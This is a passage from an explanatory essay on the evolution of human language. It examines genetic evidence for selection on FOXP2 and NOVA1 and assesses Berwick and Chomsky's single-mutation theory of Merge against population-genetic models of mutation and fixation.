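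Atkinson and colleagues attribute the apparent sign of selection to the sample's mixture of ancestries. Everyone outside Africa descends mainly from a small group that left, so their copies of a gene tend to be alike, and π is low among them. Africans are much more genetically diverse, so a few Africans in a mostly non-African sample bring in many variants that nobody else in the sample carries. This raises *S* but barely changes π.

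In the five-copy example, if one copy comes from an African and four from people outside Africa, every variant found only in the African copy adds 0.4 to π but 0.48 to *S*/a₁, which lowers D even without selection. In the 2002 data, a single Nigerian supplied 16 rare variants, about a third of all the variable sites, and these probably lowered D in the same way.

This explanation is incomplete, because mixing ancestries lowers D across the whole genome, as the averages in the table show, and the researchers compared the mixed value for *FOXP2* with equally mixed values from elsewhere. The effect of mixing probably varies from region to region, depending on how different the African copies are, which could explain why the gene still stands out a little. Besides, one stretch in twenty falls in the lowest 5 per cent by definition, so a place there is weak evidence that a gene is special. A sweep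 through the ancestors of all living people should also have left a signal in Africans and non-Africans separately.

Further checks supported the same conclusion. Fay and Wu's H was strongly negative in the mixed sample but not significant, slightly negative in non-Africans and positive in Africans. Comparing *FOXP2* only with the 3,166 genes that have a similar share of coding DNA did not change the conclusion. Atkinson and colleagues also grouped the copies of the gene by similarity and found several distinct groups, at least one of them confined to Africa. After a sweep, most copies should instead form one large cluster, with recent mutations radiating from it in a star pattern.

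D also varied erratically from one short stretch of the gene to the next. The 2002 study reported a single value for three separate introns combined, which may hide differences between them. In the table, the three introns have lower values than the whole gene in the mixed samples but do not count as exceptional, presumably because very low values are common in short stretches.

Science News' *The ‘language gene’ didn’t give humans a big leg up in evolution* attributes the apparent sign of recent selection to population growth. The version of *FOXP2* that left Africa became more common as the migrants multiplied, and other parts of the genome showed a similar pattern. The population geneticist Kirk Lohmueller, quoted in the article, says the changes in *FOXP2* may still have mattered for language. He thinks the more general lesson about evolution is that sweeps now appear to have been uncommon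 in human history.

### The regulatory site in southern Africa

Atkinson and colleagues then sequenced the region around rs114972925 again in 47 people, including seven ǂKhomani San, a Khoe-San people of South Africa, using an older and more reliable method. The ancestral form had a frequency of 43 per cent in the ǂKhomani San, 17 per cent in San from Namibia and about 7 per cent in the Luhya of Kenya. Nobody outside Africa in the worldwide panel had it.

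The 43 per cent figure comes from about 6 of 14 copies, so the true frequency in the ǂKhomani San could be from about 20 to 70 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, about 1 person in 25 would have two ancestral copies, and at 43 per cent nearly 1 in 5 would. Atkinson and colleagues note that language ability does not differ between human populations, so the derived form cannot be necessary for language. If a sweep had carried the derived form through the ancestors of everyone alive, it would also have removed the ancestral form, unless later contact had brought it back.

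A defender might answer that selection had made the derived form nearly universal but had not yet spread it to southern Africa. That would explain why the form is so common elsewhere, but the variant would still not support the late-mutation hypothesis.

In a 2,251-letter stretch of the surrounding DNA, Atkinson and colleagues also found a cluster of sites that have hardly changed across mammals but vary among living people. Sites that stay the same across mammals usually have a function that selection protects. The researchers found that this stretch has low activity in human brain tissue and brain-derived cells, along with features typical of regulatory DNA. They suggest that it once helped to control *FOXP2* and has recently lost that function in people. If this hypothesis is right, the regulatory change that looked like a gain for language was part of a loss, and people manage equally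 well with either form.

### Selection that the tests could have missed

One value in the table still favours a sweep. In the non-African part of the 1000 Genomes sample, the three introns from 2002 have a D of −2.215, in the lowest 5 per cent. The table has eight values for *FOXP2* or part of it in unmixed groups, so one exceptional result is not very surprising. If selection did act on the region outside Africa, it acted after people had left, so it cannot explain an ability that Africans share.

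The age of a sweep limits the tests more seriously. Atkinson and colleagues report that, for a variant with a 1 per cent advantage, Tajima's D works best if the sweep happened about 50,000 years ago and H works best at about 60,000. Both lose most of their power by about 90,000. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence against a sweep at Klein's date but weak evidence against one 150,000 years ago. Atkinson and colleagues accurately conclude that there is no evidence of a sweep in the past 200,000 years, but their tests could easily have missed one in the older half of that period. Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA provides the missing evidence against such a sweep for the two amino-acid changes, but there is no comparable evidence for an unknown regulatory variant.

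Wider searches also rely on methods that detect mainly recent selection. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports sweeps in ten genes that researchers have linked to language impairment and dyslexia, all after the split from archaic humans. Such methods would be expected to produce recent dates. Many of the selected variants are at high frequency only in some populations, so they are no better at explaining language in general.

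To look further back, Atkinson and colleagues used the McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares mutations that alter a protein with silent ones. Without selection for change, the ratio of the two should be the same among fixed differences between species as among variants within a species. If selection has favoured changes to the protein, there should be a surplus of protein-altering changes among the fixed differences. Between people and chimpanzees they counted 2 fixed changes that alter the protein and 11 that are silent. Among the variants within species, 6 alter the protein and 16 are silent. The score is

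1 − (11 × 6) / (2 × 16) = −1.06

and it is far from significant (*p* = 0.68). Atkinson and colleagues write that a negative score is often taken to suggest selection for change. The usual interpretation is the opposite, because a negative score means that fixed protein-altering changes are scarcer than expected. The test could not have settled the matter anyway. With only two fixed changes to the protein, chance would explain the result about 19 per cent of the time even if there were no protein-altering variants within species at all.

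That leaves the burst of change on the human branch, which Enard and colleagues found in 2002, as the best evidence that selection ever favoured the two amino acids. The reanalysis does not contradict it. Fisher (2019), one of the original team, reviewed the new work in *Human Genetics* and reported only that it had found no evidence of *recent* adaptive evolution at the gene. Strong selection could have spread both changes between the split from chimpanzees and the split from archaic humans, a window of about 5 million years. If the changes improved control of the mouth or sped up the learning of habits, as the experiments with humanised mice weakly suggest, Neanderthals and Denisovans benefited too.

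## Berwick and Chomsky's single mutation for syntax

The great age of the *FOXP2* changes doesn't count against Berwick and Chomsky's version of the hypothesis, because they never relied on that gene. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they compare it to the plans for a computer's printer, since they think it helps people express sentences in speech or sign but has little to do with how the mind builds them. They think one small mutation gave people the ability to build sentences, and they infer this from the nature of grammar, without naming a gene.

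### How Merge works

Chomsky calls the building operation Merge. It takes two units and puts them in a set, which can then serve as a unit itself. In "Mary thinks John bought the book", Merge first joins *the* and *book* into {the, book}. It then joins that set to *bought*, the result to *John*, and so on:

{Mary, {thinks, {John, {bought, {the, book}}}}}

If we ignore details such as tense, five applications of one operation build the sentence, and two more would turn it into "Peter says Mary thinks John bought the book". No rule limits how many times the operation can apply, so a finite mind can in principle build infinitely many sentences.

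A set has no order, so {the, book} and {book, the} are the same set. Merge determines which words belong together, and a separate process puts them in order when somebody speaks. That is why English can put the verb before its object and Japanese can put it after, although Merge builds the same set in both languages.

Berwick and Chomsky use the sentence "Birds that fly instinctively swim" to show the difference between structure and word order. It can mean that the birds fly by instinct or that they swim by instinct. If *instinctively* moves to the front, as in "Instinctively birds that fly swim", only the second meaning remains. *Fly* is fewer words away from *instinctively* than *swim* is, but it is one level deeper in the nested sets, and listeners interpret the sentence by its nesting.

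Merge can also join a set to something already inside it. In "Guess what John is eating", people understand *what* as the thing eaten, though they say it before *John* and not after *eating*. On Chomsky's account, Merge first builds *John is eating what* and then joins *what* to the whole expression, giving *what John is eating what*. Speakers pronounce only the first copy. Linguists call this kind of joining internal Merge, and the joining of two separate units external Merge.

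Earlier grammars needed many special rules for such patterns. Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) used 26 detailed rules for a fragment of English, and linguists could not see how anything so complicated could have evolved. A single operation looked much easier to evolve.

### The argument of *Why Only Us*

The argument has five steps:

1. Syntax reduces to Merge. Other features of grammar follow from the need to compute efficiently, or belong to the separate business of turning sentences into sound or gesture.
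2. A person either has Merge or lacks it. Getting from seven-word sentences to unlimited ones takes the same operation as getting there from nothing, so there was never a simpler language with only short sentences.
3. Time was short. There was no language about 200,000 years ago, when people with modern bodies appeared in Africa, and everybody had it by the exodus about 60,000 years ago.
4. The first benefit was to thought. Someone with Merge could plan and reason better even if nobody else had it, and communication came later.
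5. One mutation therefore produced Merge, perhaps by slightly rewiring the brain.

Berwick and Chomsky state their conclusion with varying confidence. They call a minor mutation "the simplest assumption", to be kept unless counterevidence appears. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Martins and Boeckx quote, they make the much stronger claim that no series of small steps could lead to an infinite yield.

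Berwick and Chomsky describe the reduction of syntax to Merge as "very far from established", though more plausible than it was. Even if the reduction succeeds, Merge needs units to combine. A speaker has 30,000 to 50,000 words or word-like units, each tied to a concept, and nobody knows how people came by them. According to MIT News, Berwick and Chomsky readily acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how people became able to think in abstract concepts. So the mutation they propose would have added an essential ability to a mind that already had most of the others.

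The short window depends on Klein's great leap, or something like it, since the only evidence that nobody had language 200,000 years ago is the lack of symbolic objects. Berwick and Chomsky suggest that Merge appeared perhaps 80,000 years ago. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace (2017), in *A review of Robert C. Berwick and Noam Chomsky's Why Only Us*, take that as the book's date for the single mutation and dispute the argument. The date fits badly with the family tree of living people, since the ancestors of the Khoe-San had probably separated from other Africans tens of thousands of years earlier.

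### The first speaker's problem

If language was mainly for communication, the first person to have it would have gained nothing, because nobody else could have understood them. Geneticists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a variant's advantage depends on how common it is. A variant for communication would be nearly useless until many people had it, so it would have to become common by luck before selection could favor it.

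de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, calculated how much this matters, and found that it makes fixation far less likely even when the eventual advantage is very large. Suppose a variant doubles the number of offspring once everybody has it, but its advantage is proportional to its frequency until then. In a population of 1,500, their method gives a new copy about a 1.5 per cent chance of reaching fixation. If the whole advantage is there from the start, the chance is about 49 per cent.

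Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by arguing that the benefit was to thought. They give several reasons. Most use of language, they say, is people silently talking to themselves. Sign languages have much the same structure as spoken ones, which suggests that the means of expression is secondary. And dropping the second *what* from "what John is eating what" saves the speaker effort but leaves the listener to work out where the word belongs. They conclude that languages sacrifice ease of communication for ease of computation.

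None of this shows what the original benefit of language was. People now do much of their silent talking in a language they learned from others, so how often they do it today is poor evidence of what language was first for. Saving the speaker effort is also useful in communication, provided that listeners can usually recover the meaning. Berwick and Chomsky themselves write that frequency-dependent effects "might be exactly what would be expected" where people with and without language lived together. They set these effects aside because game theory, the mathematics for studying them, works best for large populations in equilibrium, while early human populations were small and changing.

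The first speaker could also have talked with some of the family, because on average half the children of a person with one copy of the variant inherit it. This makes the lack of other speakers less of a problem for any theory based on communication, but de Boer and colleagues' calculation does not account for it because it assumes random mixing.

### Whether half of Merge is possible

The claim that one either has Merge or lacks it is about an abstract description of what the mind does. Martins and Boeckx object that such a description does not show how many mutations were needed to build a brain that does it. They borrow a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision, between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Merge is a description at the level of the problem, while mutations change the physical parts, so an operation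 that has no parts in the abstract description may still need hundreds in the brain.

A trait can be all-or-nothing and still have many causes. Guinea pigs normally have three toes on each hind foot, but some have four. In the 1930s the geneticist Sewall Wright showed that several genes, along with conditions before birth, influence whether the extra toe grows, and that it grows only when their combined effect passes a threshold. Merge could likewise have appeared abruptly after many small changes had accumulated. The last change would have looked decisive, but it would have had no effect without the earlier ones.

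Martins and Boeckx add that people are bad at imagining intermediate stages. They say the same reasoning could be used to argue that counting and walking on two legs each arose from a single mutation, since half-counting and half-bipedalism sound absurd. But chimpanzees do walk upright for short distances, so half-bipedalism exists.

Martins and Boeckx also dispute that Merge has no parts, and propose that external Merge could have come before internal Merge. Their evidence is that sentences link words in two patterns, nested and crossed. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the links are nested, because the pair *dog* and *chased* sits inside the pair *cat* and *escaped*. Swiss German also allows crossed links, as if English had "we Hans the house helped paint", where *Hans* goes with *helped* and *the house* with *paint*. Crossed links take more memory to process, and they need a more powerful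 kind of grammar in the hierarchy that Chomsky devised in the 1950s. Martins and Boeckx suggest that external Merge made nested links possible and internal Merge added crossed ones, possibly thousands of years later. They claim only that the formal description doesn't rule this out, not that it happened.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019) replied in the same journal with *All or nothing*, which raises three objections to the two-step proposal. First, Chomsky's hierarchy classifies rules for ordered strings of symbols, whereas Merge produces unordered sets. Second, internal Merge is not specific to crossed links, since on standard analyses it produces the nested links in ordinary sentences such as "where are you going". Third, external Merge is arguably harder than internal Merge, because it has to search the whole vocabulary for something to join, while internal Merge searches only the expression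 already built.

Their main point is that Merge is simpler than either of its supposed precursors. Plain Merge joins any two things. External Merge joins two things only if they are separate, and internal Merge joins them only if one is inside the other. A theory in which both restricted versions evolved first needs more assumptions than one in which unrestricted Merge evolved in one step, and it explains nothing more.

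The answer succeeds against the two-step proposal. But Berwick and Chomsky also agree with Martins and Boeckx that formal simplicity does not determine the number of evolutionary steps. They say they never thought otherwise, and that many steps must have come before Merge. So the simplicity of Merge cannot show that one mutation produced it. Their remaining argument is a preference for the theory with the fewest assumptions, which applies to descriptions of grammar. The claim that a single mutation can build the necessary circuit is an extra assumption about brains, and it needs its own evidence.

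Berwick and Chomsky have some evidence that small genetic changes can have large effects. They quote Franck Ramus and Simon Fisher, of the *FOXP2* work, who argue that a change in one gene for a signalling molecule could connect two previously unconnected brain areas. They also cite sticklebacks, small fish that have pelvic spines in the sea but have lost them in some lakes through a mutation in one genetic switch. However, it is much easier for one mutation to remove a structure than to add one.

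It is also unclear whether the ability to build sentences without limit is all or nothing. A mind that could nest phrases only three deep would lack Merge as Chomsky defines it, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from ours, because people soon lose track of nested clauses. Almost nobody can follow "The cat the dog the man owned chased escaped" at first hearing, though it is grammatical. If the limit on nesting had risen gradually over many generations, each rise could have been useful. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition answer that the limit lies in memory, and that the underlying ability has no limit because people can work the sentence out with pencil and paper. This is reasonable, but it means that the sudden change from limited to unlimited nesting took place in an idealised ability, while natural selection acted on what people could actually do.

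The review of the book in Inference (2017) argues more generally that anyone who asks why we have language must find a path from other animals' abilities to ours, however wide the gap. Berwick and Chomsky could reply that one step on that path may have been large.

### The chance that a mutation spreads

De Boer and colleagues examined the argument from the short window, that several mutations would have been less likely than one to arise and spread in the time available. For the sake of argument, they accepted the rest of the proposal, including that the benefit was to thought and that the population was small. Geneticists estimate an effective population size of at most 10,000 to 15,000 people at the time, and groups of modern hunter-gatherers that speak one language average about 1,500.

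They separated the probability of the whole event into two parts, the chance that a mutation with a given advantage arises and the chance that it then reaches fixation. For the second part they used a formula derived from the work of the geneticist Motoo Kimura:

*P* = (1 − e^(−4*Nps*/(2 + *s*))) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*/(2 + *s*)))

Here *N* is the population size, *p* is the variant's starting frequency and *s* is the advantage of having one copy. A new mutation starts as one copy out of 2*N*, so *p* is 1/(2*N*) and the top line becomes 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)). In a population of 1,500, the bottom line is practically 1 for any advantage of 1 per cent or more, so it can be ignored.

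If *s* = 1, meaning that carriers leave twice as many offspring, the chance of fixation is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 0.49. With *s* = 0.1 it is about 0.09, and with *s* = 0.01 about 0.01. For small advantages, these chances are roughly half what the usual 2*s* rule gives, because this version lets the number of copies fluctuate more from one generation to the next. The difference hardly affects the comparison, since it applies to small and large mutations alike.

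The calculation assumes that one copy of the mutation gives the whole benefit, as it must if a person either has Merge or lacks it. If a person needed two copies, the first carriers would gain nothing, and the mutation would have to become fairly common by drift before two carriers were likely to have a child together. De Boer and colleagues find that such a mutation has a very low chance of fixation even if its advantage is large.

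Berwick and Chomsky themselves stress the danger that a new mutation will be lost early. They mention a rearrangement of chromosome 17 in Iceland whose female carriers have about 10 per cent more children on average, although 764 of the carriers in the study had none. They calculate that a single new copy with a 10 per cent advantage has a one-in-three chance of vanishing in the first generation, only slightly less than a copy with no advantage. They also say that such a variant is 99 per cent safe from loss only when there are about 461 copies, which seems too high. The standard formula gives about 24 copies for a 10 per cent advantage, and 461 for an advantage of half a per cent.

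A mutation with a huge advantage is thus fairly safe once it exists, while one with a small advantage usually disappears. But neither this nor the supposed lack of time for several mutations is a strong reason to favour one big mutation, because several small ones can spread through a population at once. If one is lost, another with a similar effect will probably turn up. They also need not all reach fixation, since people can differ a little in a trait that many genes affect.

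Each mutation would also spread fairly quickly. By standard theory, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage that escapes early loss reaches fixation in a population of 1,500 in about 250 generations, or some 7,500 years. Ten in succession would take about 75,000 years, or less if they overlapped, not counting the wait for each to arise. *Analysis of mutation and fixation for language* (2020), a short companion paper, concludes that complex traits can evolve quickly if populations are not too large and selection stays constant.

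Fixation therefore does not favor either view, because both reasonably explain why everyone has language today, provided that the mutations arose at all.

### The chance that a mutation arises

To estimate how often mutations of different sizes arise, de Boer and colleagues relied on a theory by the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr. He reasoned that a living species is already well adapted, so that only a few of its possible mutations would improve it. Those few lie at the extreme end of a large collection, and the mathematics of extremes predicts how their sizes are distributed. Small improvements should be common, and larger ones should become rarer at an exponential rate:

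*f*(*s*) = *α*e^(−*αs*)

De Boer and colleagues set *α* at 30, so the average advantage of a new beneficial mutation, 1/*α*, is about 3 per cent. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage greater than *s* is e^(−30*s*). For *s* = 0.1 that is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. For *s* = 1 it is e^(−30), or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Multiplying a mutation's chance of arising by its chance of spreading gives the mix of mutations that change a species. The table shows the rounded shares for *α* = 30.

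| Advantage of the mutation | Share of new beneficial mutations | Chance of fixation | Share of those that reach fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 26% | below 1% | 4% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 69% | 1% to 9% | 78% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 5% | 9% to 49% | 19% |
| Above 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | above 49% | 1 in 700 billion |

Mutations with very small advantages are common, but nearly all of them are lost. Those with an advantage above 100 per cent would often survive, but they almost never arise. Most evolutionary change therefore comes from mutations with advantages of a few per cent, and the average advantage among mutations that reach fixation is about 6.5 per cent.

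De Boer and colleagues then asked how many such mutations it would take to reach a total advantage of 1. In repeated runs, they drew mutations at random from this mix by computer and added up the advantages until the sum passed 1. With an average advantage of 0.065, that takes about 16 mutations, or about 12 if the advantages compound instead of adding. Nearly every run included at least one large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. They conclude that language most probably came from a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

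This agrees with evolutionary theory that Berwick and Chomsky themselves cite. They criticise other writers for following the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who argued in 1930 that adaptation proceeds by tiny steps. Kimura later pointed out that tiny improvements are the most easily lost, and Orr concluded that adaptation usually takes a few large steps followed by many smaller ones. Berwick and Chomsky are right that this allows for a large first step, but in Orr's account more steps follow, and de Boer and colleagues built their model on his work.

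### What the model assumes

The estimate of *α* comes from a small set of mutations in an RNA virus, measured by Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues. Estimating *α* requires data on the advantages of mutations as they arise, before selection removes most of them, and such data exist only for organisms that evolve very quickly. The virus data put *α* at 37 or 53, depending on the statistical method. De Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid bias against large mutations, and according to the companion paper, realistic values are higher.

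Nobody knows whether mutations that help a virus to multiply are a good guide to mutations that affect human brains. But even if *α* were moderately wrong, a single step of this size would still be very unlikely. If the true value were 10, an advantage above 1 would occur in only 1 beneficial mutation out of about 22,000. For such an advantage to be reasonably common, say 1 in 20, *α* would have to be about 3, which would mean that the average beneficial mutation gave carriers a third more offspring.

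The shape of the curve is less certain. The figure of 1 in 10 trillion comes from extending the curve to an advantage of 1, which is 30 times the average and far beyond anything in the virus data. If the probability of very large improvements falls more slowly than exponentially, the true figure could be millions of times higher, and a small sample would look much the same. The calculation is therefore good evidence that large mutations are rare, but it doesn't reliably show how rare they are.

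The total advantage matters even more, and de Boer and colleagues assumed it. They call a gain of 1 modest, although it means twice as many offspring. Berwick and Chomsky give no figure for Merge's advantage, but in their book they treat 10 per cent as huge and cite it as the upper limit for *LCT*, the milk-digestion gene and one of the strongest cases of recent selection in people. Even a gain of 1 per cent can be enough for a variant to spread in time.

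If the required gain is 0.1, about one in five of the mutations that reach fixation would be large enough alone, and the average number needed would fall from 16 to between 2 and 3. A single mutation would still be less likely than several, but no longer absurd. However, defenders who make this reply would find it harder to claim that the mutation transformed human life at once, because its advantage would be smaller.

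The simulation also does not measure time, so it does not show that 16 mutations would fit into the window. Berwick and Chomsky cite an estimate that about 700 beneficial mutations arose in the human lineage over what they count as 200,000 years, of which about 14, with advantages of 1 per cent, would have reached fixation. Those 14 would have to cover every kind of adaptation, from resisting disease to coping with new food, so 16 for language alone is too many. Either language needed a smaller total gain, or selection drew on variants that were already common, or the process began well before *Homo sapiens*. But the estimate does not require a single-mutation theory, since the window has room for about 14.

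The model also assumes that intermediate steps towards Merge were useful. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that their account, in which the ability for Merge could rest on many mutations, conflicts with Berwick and Chomsky's view that one either has Merge or lacks it. If every stage before the last had been useless, selection would not have favoured the earlier mutations, and there would be no advantages for the model to add up. The model therefore cannot refute the claim that having only part of Merge would have been useless. The case against that claim has to come from Martins and Boeckx's argument, and from the possibility that the earlier changes were useful for something other than language, such as memory or planning.

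### An event that happened once

Low probability is a weaker objection to an event that happened only once, and as far as anybody knows, only one lineage of animals has ever acquired language. Berwick and Chomsky quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who estimated that there may have been as many as 50 billion species since life began and that only one had the intelligence to establish a civilisation. They also cite John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who listed eight major transitions in the history of life and judged that six of them, including language, happened only once. If language were easy to evolve, more species would probably have it. Only a species with language can wonder where language came from, so the fact that we have it does not show that it was likely to evolve.

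This answers the objection that a single mutation was too improbable to have happened, but it does not make the mutation the best explanation. The rarity of language is just as compatible with a long series of changes that few lineages completed. If both routes lead to one species with language, the less improbable route is still the better guess.

How improbable a single mutation was depends on whether any single change to human DNA could have produced Merge, which the model does not address. Suppose that exactly one change to one DNA letter could have done so, and that it gave a 10 per cent advantage. In a population of 10,000, the chance that this change would occur between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, and then survive by de Boer and colleagues' formula, is about 1 in 30. If a hundred different changes could each have done this, it would very probably have happened. These odds are far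 higher than 1 in 10 trillion because they assume that such a mutation was possible, and no geneticist has found one.

De Boer and colleagues thus refute the claim that a short window requires a single mutation, but a single mutation remains possible. However, a mutation that doubled its carriers' number of offspring 80,000 years ago would have left a very wide sweep in the genome, and Mallick and colleagues found none of roughly that age. Berwick and Chomsky call it "unsettling" that nobody has found unambiguous evidence of a sweep from around the time our species emerged. They suggest that sweeps may be rare because evolution mostly uses variants that are already present. If language evolved that way, it did not need a new mutation.

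## NOVA1 and TKTL1, the later single-gene candidates

Berwick and Chomsky never named a gene for Merge. Other researchers start from the few proteins that differ between living people and archaic humans and ask what each difference does. *FOXP2* dropped off this list when Neanderthals turned out to have the same protein as living people. Researchers have since turned to *NOVA1*, which some connect with speech, and *TKTL1*, which some connect with the number of neurons in the front of the brain.

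### A list that keeps shrinking

Prüfer and colleagues found 96 amino-acid changes that everyone in their sample of living people shared and archaic humans lacked. *Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids alters neurodevelopment* (Trujillo, Rice and colleagues, 2021) repeated the search with more varied present-day genomes and a second high-quality Neanderthal genome, and found 61. Its list excludes the sex chromosomes, so it omits *TKTL1*, which is on the X chromosome.

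Other counts differ because researchers use different criteria. *Predicting Archaic Hominin Phenotypes from Genomic Data* gives 802 fixed single-letter differences within genes, including silent ones. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx (2019), in *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins*, looked for changes that most, but not necessarily all, living people have, and found them in the proteins of 571 genes. Only 42 changes in their catalogue seemed to be present in everybody.

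Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, checked 37 of those 42 changes in about 455,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study that collects volunteers' DNA. At 17 of the 37 sites, they found at least one person with the ancestral variant, for a total of 103 people. That leaves 20 changes that may be universal, and the researchers expect the true number to be smaller. People of African and East Asian ancestry made up only about 1.5 per cent of the sample, yet each group included nearly as many carriers as the Europeans did. Geneticists had compiled the earlier lists mainly from European genomes, which hid much of this variation.

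A few carriers may have the old form because a new mutation reversed the original one. But five people, all of African ancestry, had the ancestral variant at three separate sites in the gene *SPAG5*. Three reversals in one gene would be very unlikely, so these people more probably inherited an old stretch of DNA that never fully disappeared.

A change can also drop off the list if it turns up in archaic humans. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* examined genes that help pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. For five of them, none of the seven to ten archaic individuals with usable DNA convincingly had the modern protein change. But some Neanderthals had a modern-looking version of another gene, *KNL1*.

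Being on the list is weak evidence that a change mattered. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, so a list of several dozen would include some intriguing brain genes even if none of the changes affected the mind. The search also leaves out regulatory DNA, which *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development* describes as potentially just as important.

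### A change in nearly everyone

NOVA1 is a protein that helps neurons edit RNA. When a cell reads a gene, it makes an RNA copy, then cuts out the introns and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Cells can also leave out some exons, a process called alternative splicing, so one gene can produce several versions of a protein. NOVA1 attaches to RNA and influences which exons stay in.

Researchers discovered the NOVA1 protein through a rare autoimmune disease. Some tumours produce the protein, and the immune system's attack on it spreads to the brain, where it disrupts the control of movement. Mice without the gene die soon after birth. One patient who lacked one of the two copies had delayed language, learning disabilities and hyperactivity. As with the KE family, the case shows that the affected gene is necessary for normal development, but a single patient with such varied problems provides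 little evidence about language in particular.

Most mammals have the amino acid isoleucine at position 197 of the NOVA1 protein, but nearly all living people have valine, a change written as I197V. (Trujillo and colleagues describe the same change but number the position 200.) Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found isoleucine in three Neanderthals and a Denisovan. All but six of 650,058 sequences from living people had valine, and five of those six came from people of Asian descent.

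Isoleucine and valine are very similar amino acids, but valine has one carbon atom fewer. Tajima and colleagues suggest that valine has an extra carbon atom, which lets this part of the protein touch its neighbours in new ways, so their explanation needs revising. NOVA2, a closely related brain protein, already has valine at this position in both people and mice.

### How strongly selection acted

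Tajima and colleagues used several tests to check whether selection had favoured valine. They first measured how common variants are across the whole gene. In 121,412 genomes, the average frequency of variants in *NOVA1* was at most 0.07 per cent, compared with 0.99 per cent for *NOVA2* and 0.42 per cent for genes on chromosome 14, where *NOVA1* lies. Selection evidently removes most changes to this protein. That makes the one change that spread more interesting, but it doesn't show that selection favoured it.

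Tajima's D (named after a different Tajima) was −2.48 for *NOVA1*, lower than the −2.20 that drew attention to *FOXP2*. A low value reflects a surplus of rare variants, which can result from the spread of a beneficial variant or from selection against harmful ones. Tajima and colleagues interpret the *NOVA1* value as evidence of the latter. Neighbouring genes have higher values, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

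They next tried the DH test, which combines Tajima's D with Fay and Wu's H and is less affected by population growth or selection against harmful variants. It gave *p* = 0.046, which they call "only suggestive" because they had run several tests. The caution is sensible, since five independent tests on a gene with no history of selection would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time.

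In their most informative test, one program reconstructed the family tree of this stretch of DNA in living and archaic people, and another found the selection coefficient that best explained how valine had spread along that tree. The estimate was *s* = 0.00082, with *p* = 0.019. The researchers ran the same analysis on 38 other variants that geneticists had suspected of being under selection. Of these, 33 gave a smaller coefficient or no significant result, and the other five had stronger support than *NOVA1*.

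Tajima and colleagues describe the selection as strong, meaning strong compared with drift. Their measure, 2*N*ₑ*s*, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, is about 19, and drift dominates when it is below 1. The advantage in number of children is still tiny. If *s* is the advantage of one copy and two copies give twice as much, as in the earlier calculations, carriers of one copy would have about 8 extra children for every 10,000 born to non-carriers.

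Such a variant spreads slowly. By standard theory, a new variant that reaches fixation takes on average about

*t* = (2/*s*)(ln(4*Ns*) + 0.577)

generations. The researchers' figure of 19 implies a population of about 11,600, which makes 4*Ns* equal to 38. The formula then gives about 10,000 generations, or 300,000 years. Drift alone would take well over a million years. Some programs define *s* as the advantage of two copies, and on that definition the spread would take about half a million years.

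This is much too slow for Klein's date. Living populations began to separate somewhere between 300,000 and 120,000 years ago, and they all have valine. If the mutation took 300,000 years to spread and had finished before even the later of those dates, it arose more than 400,000 years ago, before the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*. It could have arisen then, since the split from archaic humans was roughly 600,000 years ago, but that would be too early for the late-mutation hypothesis.

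The estimate of *s* is uncertain, and its *p*-value of 0.019 implies a range of very roughly 0.0001 to 0.0015 if the error is about the same in both directions. Even at the top of that range, the variant would take about 190,000 years to spread. Individual variants can spread faster than average, and contact between separated populations could have completed the spread later. But Klein's mutation would have needed an advantage of about 3 per cent, nearly 40 times the estimate for *NOVA1*, and the doubling of offspring that de Boer and colleagues assumed for Merge is more than a thousand times that estimate.

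A sweep this weak would also clear variation from only about 8,000 letters, a twelfth as many as a sweep with a coefficient of 0.01. For each of their 61 changes, Trujillo and colleagues had measured the surrounding stretch in which no living person carries a derived variant known from archaic genomes. The stretch around the *NOVA1* change is 4,400 letters long, the third longest of the 61. That is compatible with a weak, old sweep, but drift could have produced it too. Tajima and colleagues write in their discussion that the results "confirm" strong positive selection, but their tests don't support a claim that strong.

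### Mice with the human NOVA1

Tajima and colleagues then edited the mouse gene so that its protein had valine at position 197. The edited mice grew normally and matched unedited mice in fertility, relative brain size, and performance on tests of movement and memory.

The change hardly affected how the protein attaches to RNA. In a test tube, the two versions bound a piece of RNA about equally tightly, with dissociation constants (a measure of how readily two molecules come apart) of 105.8 and 104.8. In the midbrain, the researchers found 26,155 binding sites for the human version and 27,720 for the mouse version, and the amount of binding at each site was almost identical in the two groups. Only one gene, *Gkn3*, differed significantly in its overall activity in the midbrain.

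Splicing changed more. At 720 places in midbrain RNA, the share of copies that included a particular piece differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two groups of four mice. These changes affected the RNA of 630 genes, but the researchers found NOVA1 attached to the RNA of only 41 per cent of them. Some of the changes in the other genes may be indirect effects, and some may be chance. Removing the NOVA proteins altogether had larger effects in earlier experiments.

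Four of the affected genes, including *Auts2* and *Nrxn2*, are among the 22 that a standard database associates with vocal behaviour. Random samples of genes contained 0.71 of the 22 on average, so four is more than chance would usually produce. But the researchers examined several behavioural categories, of which vocal behaviour scored highest, and the result depends on only four genes.

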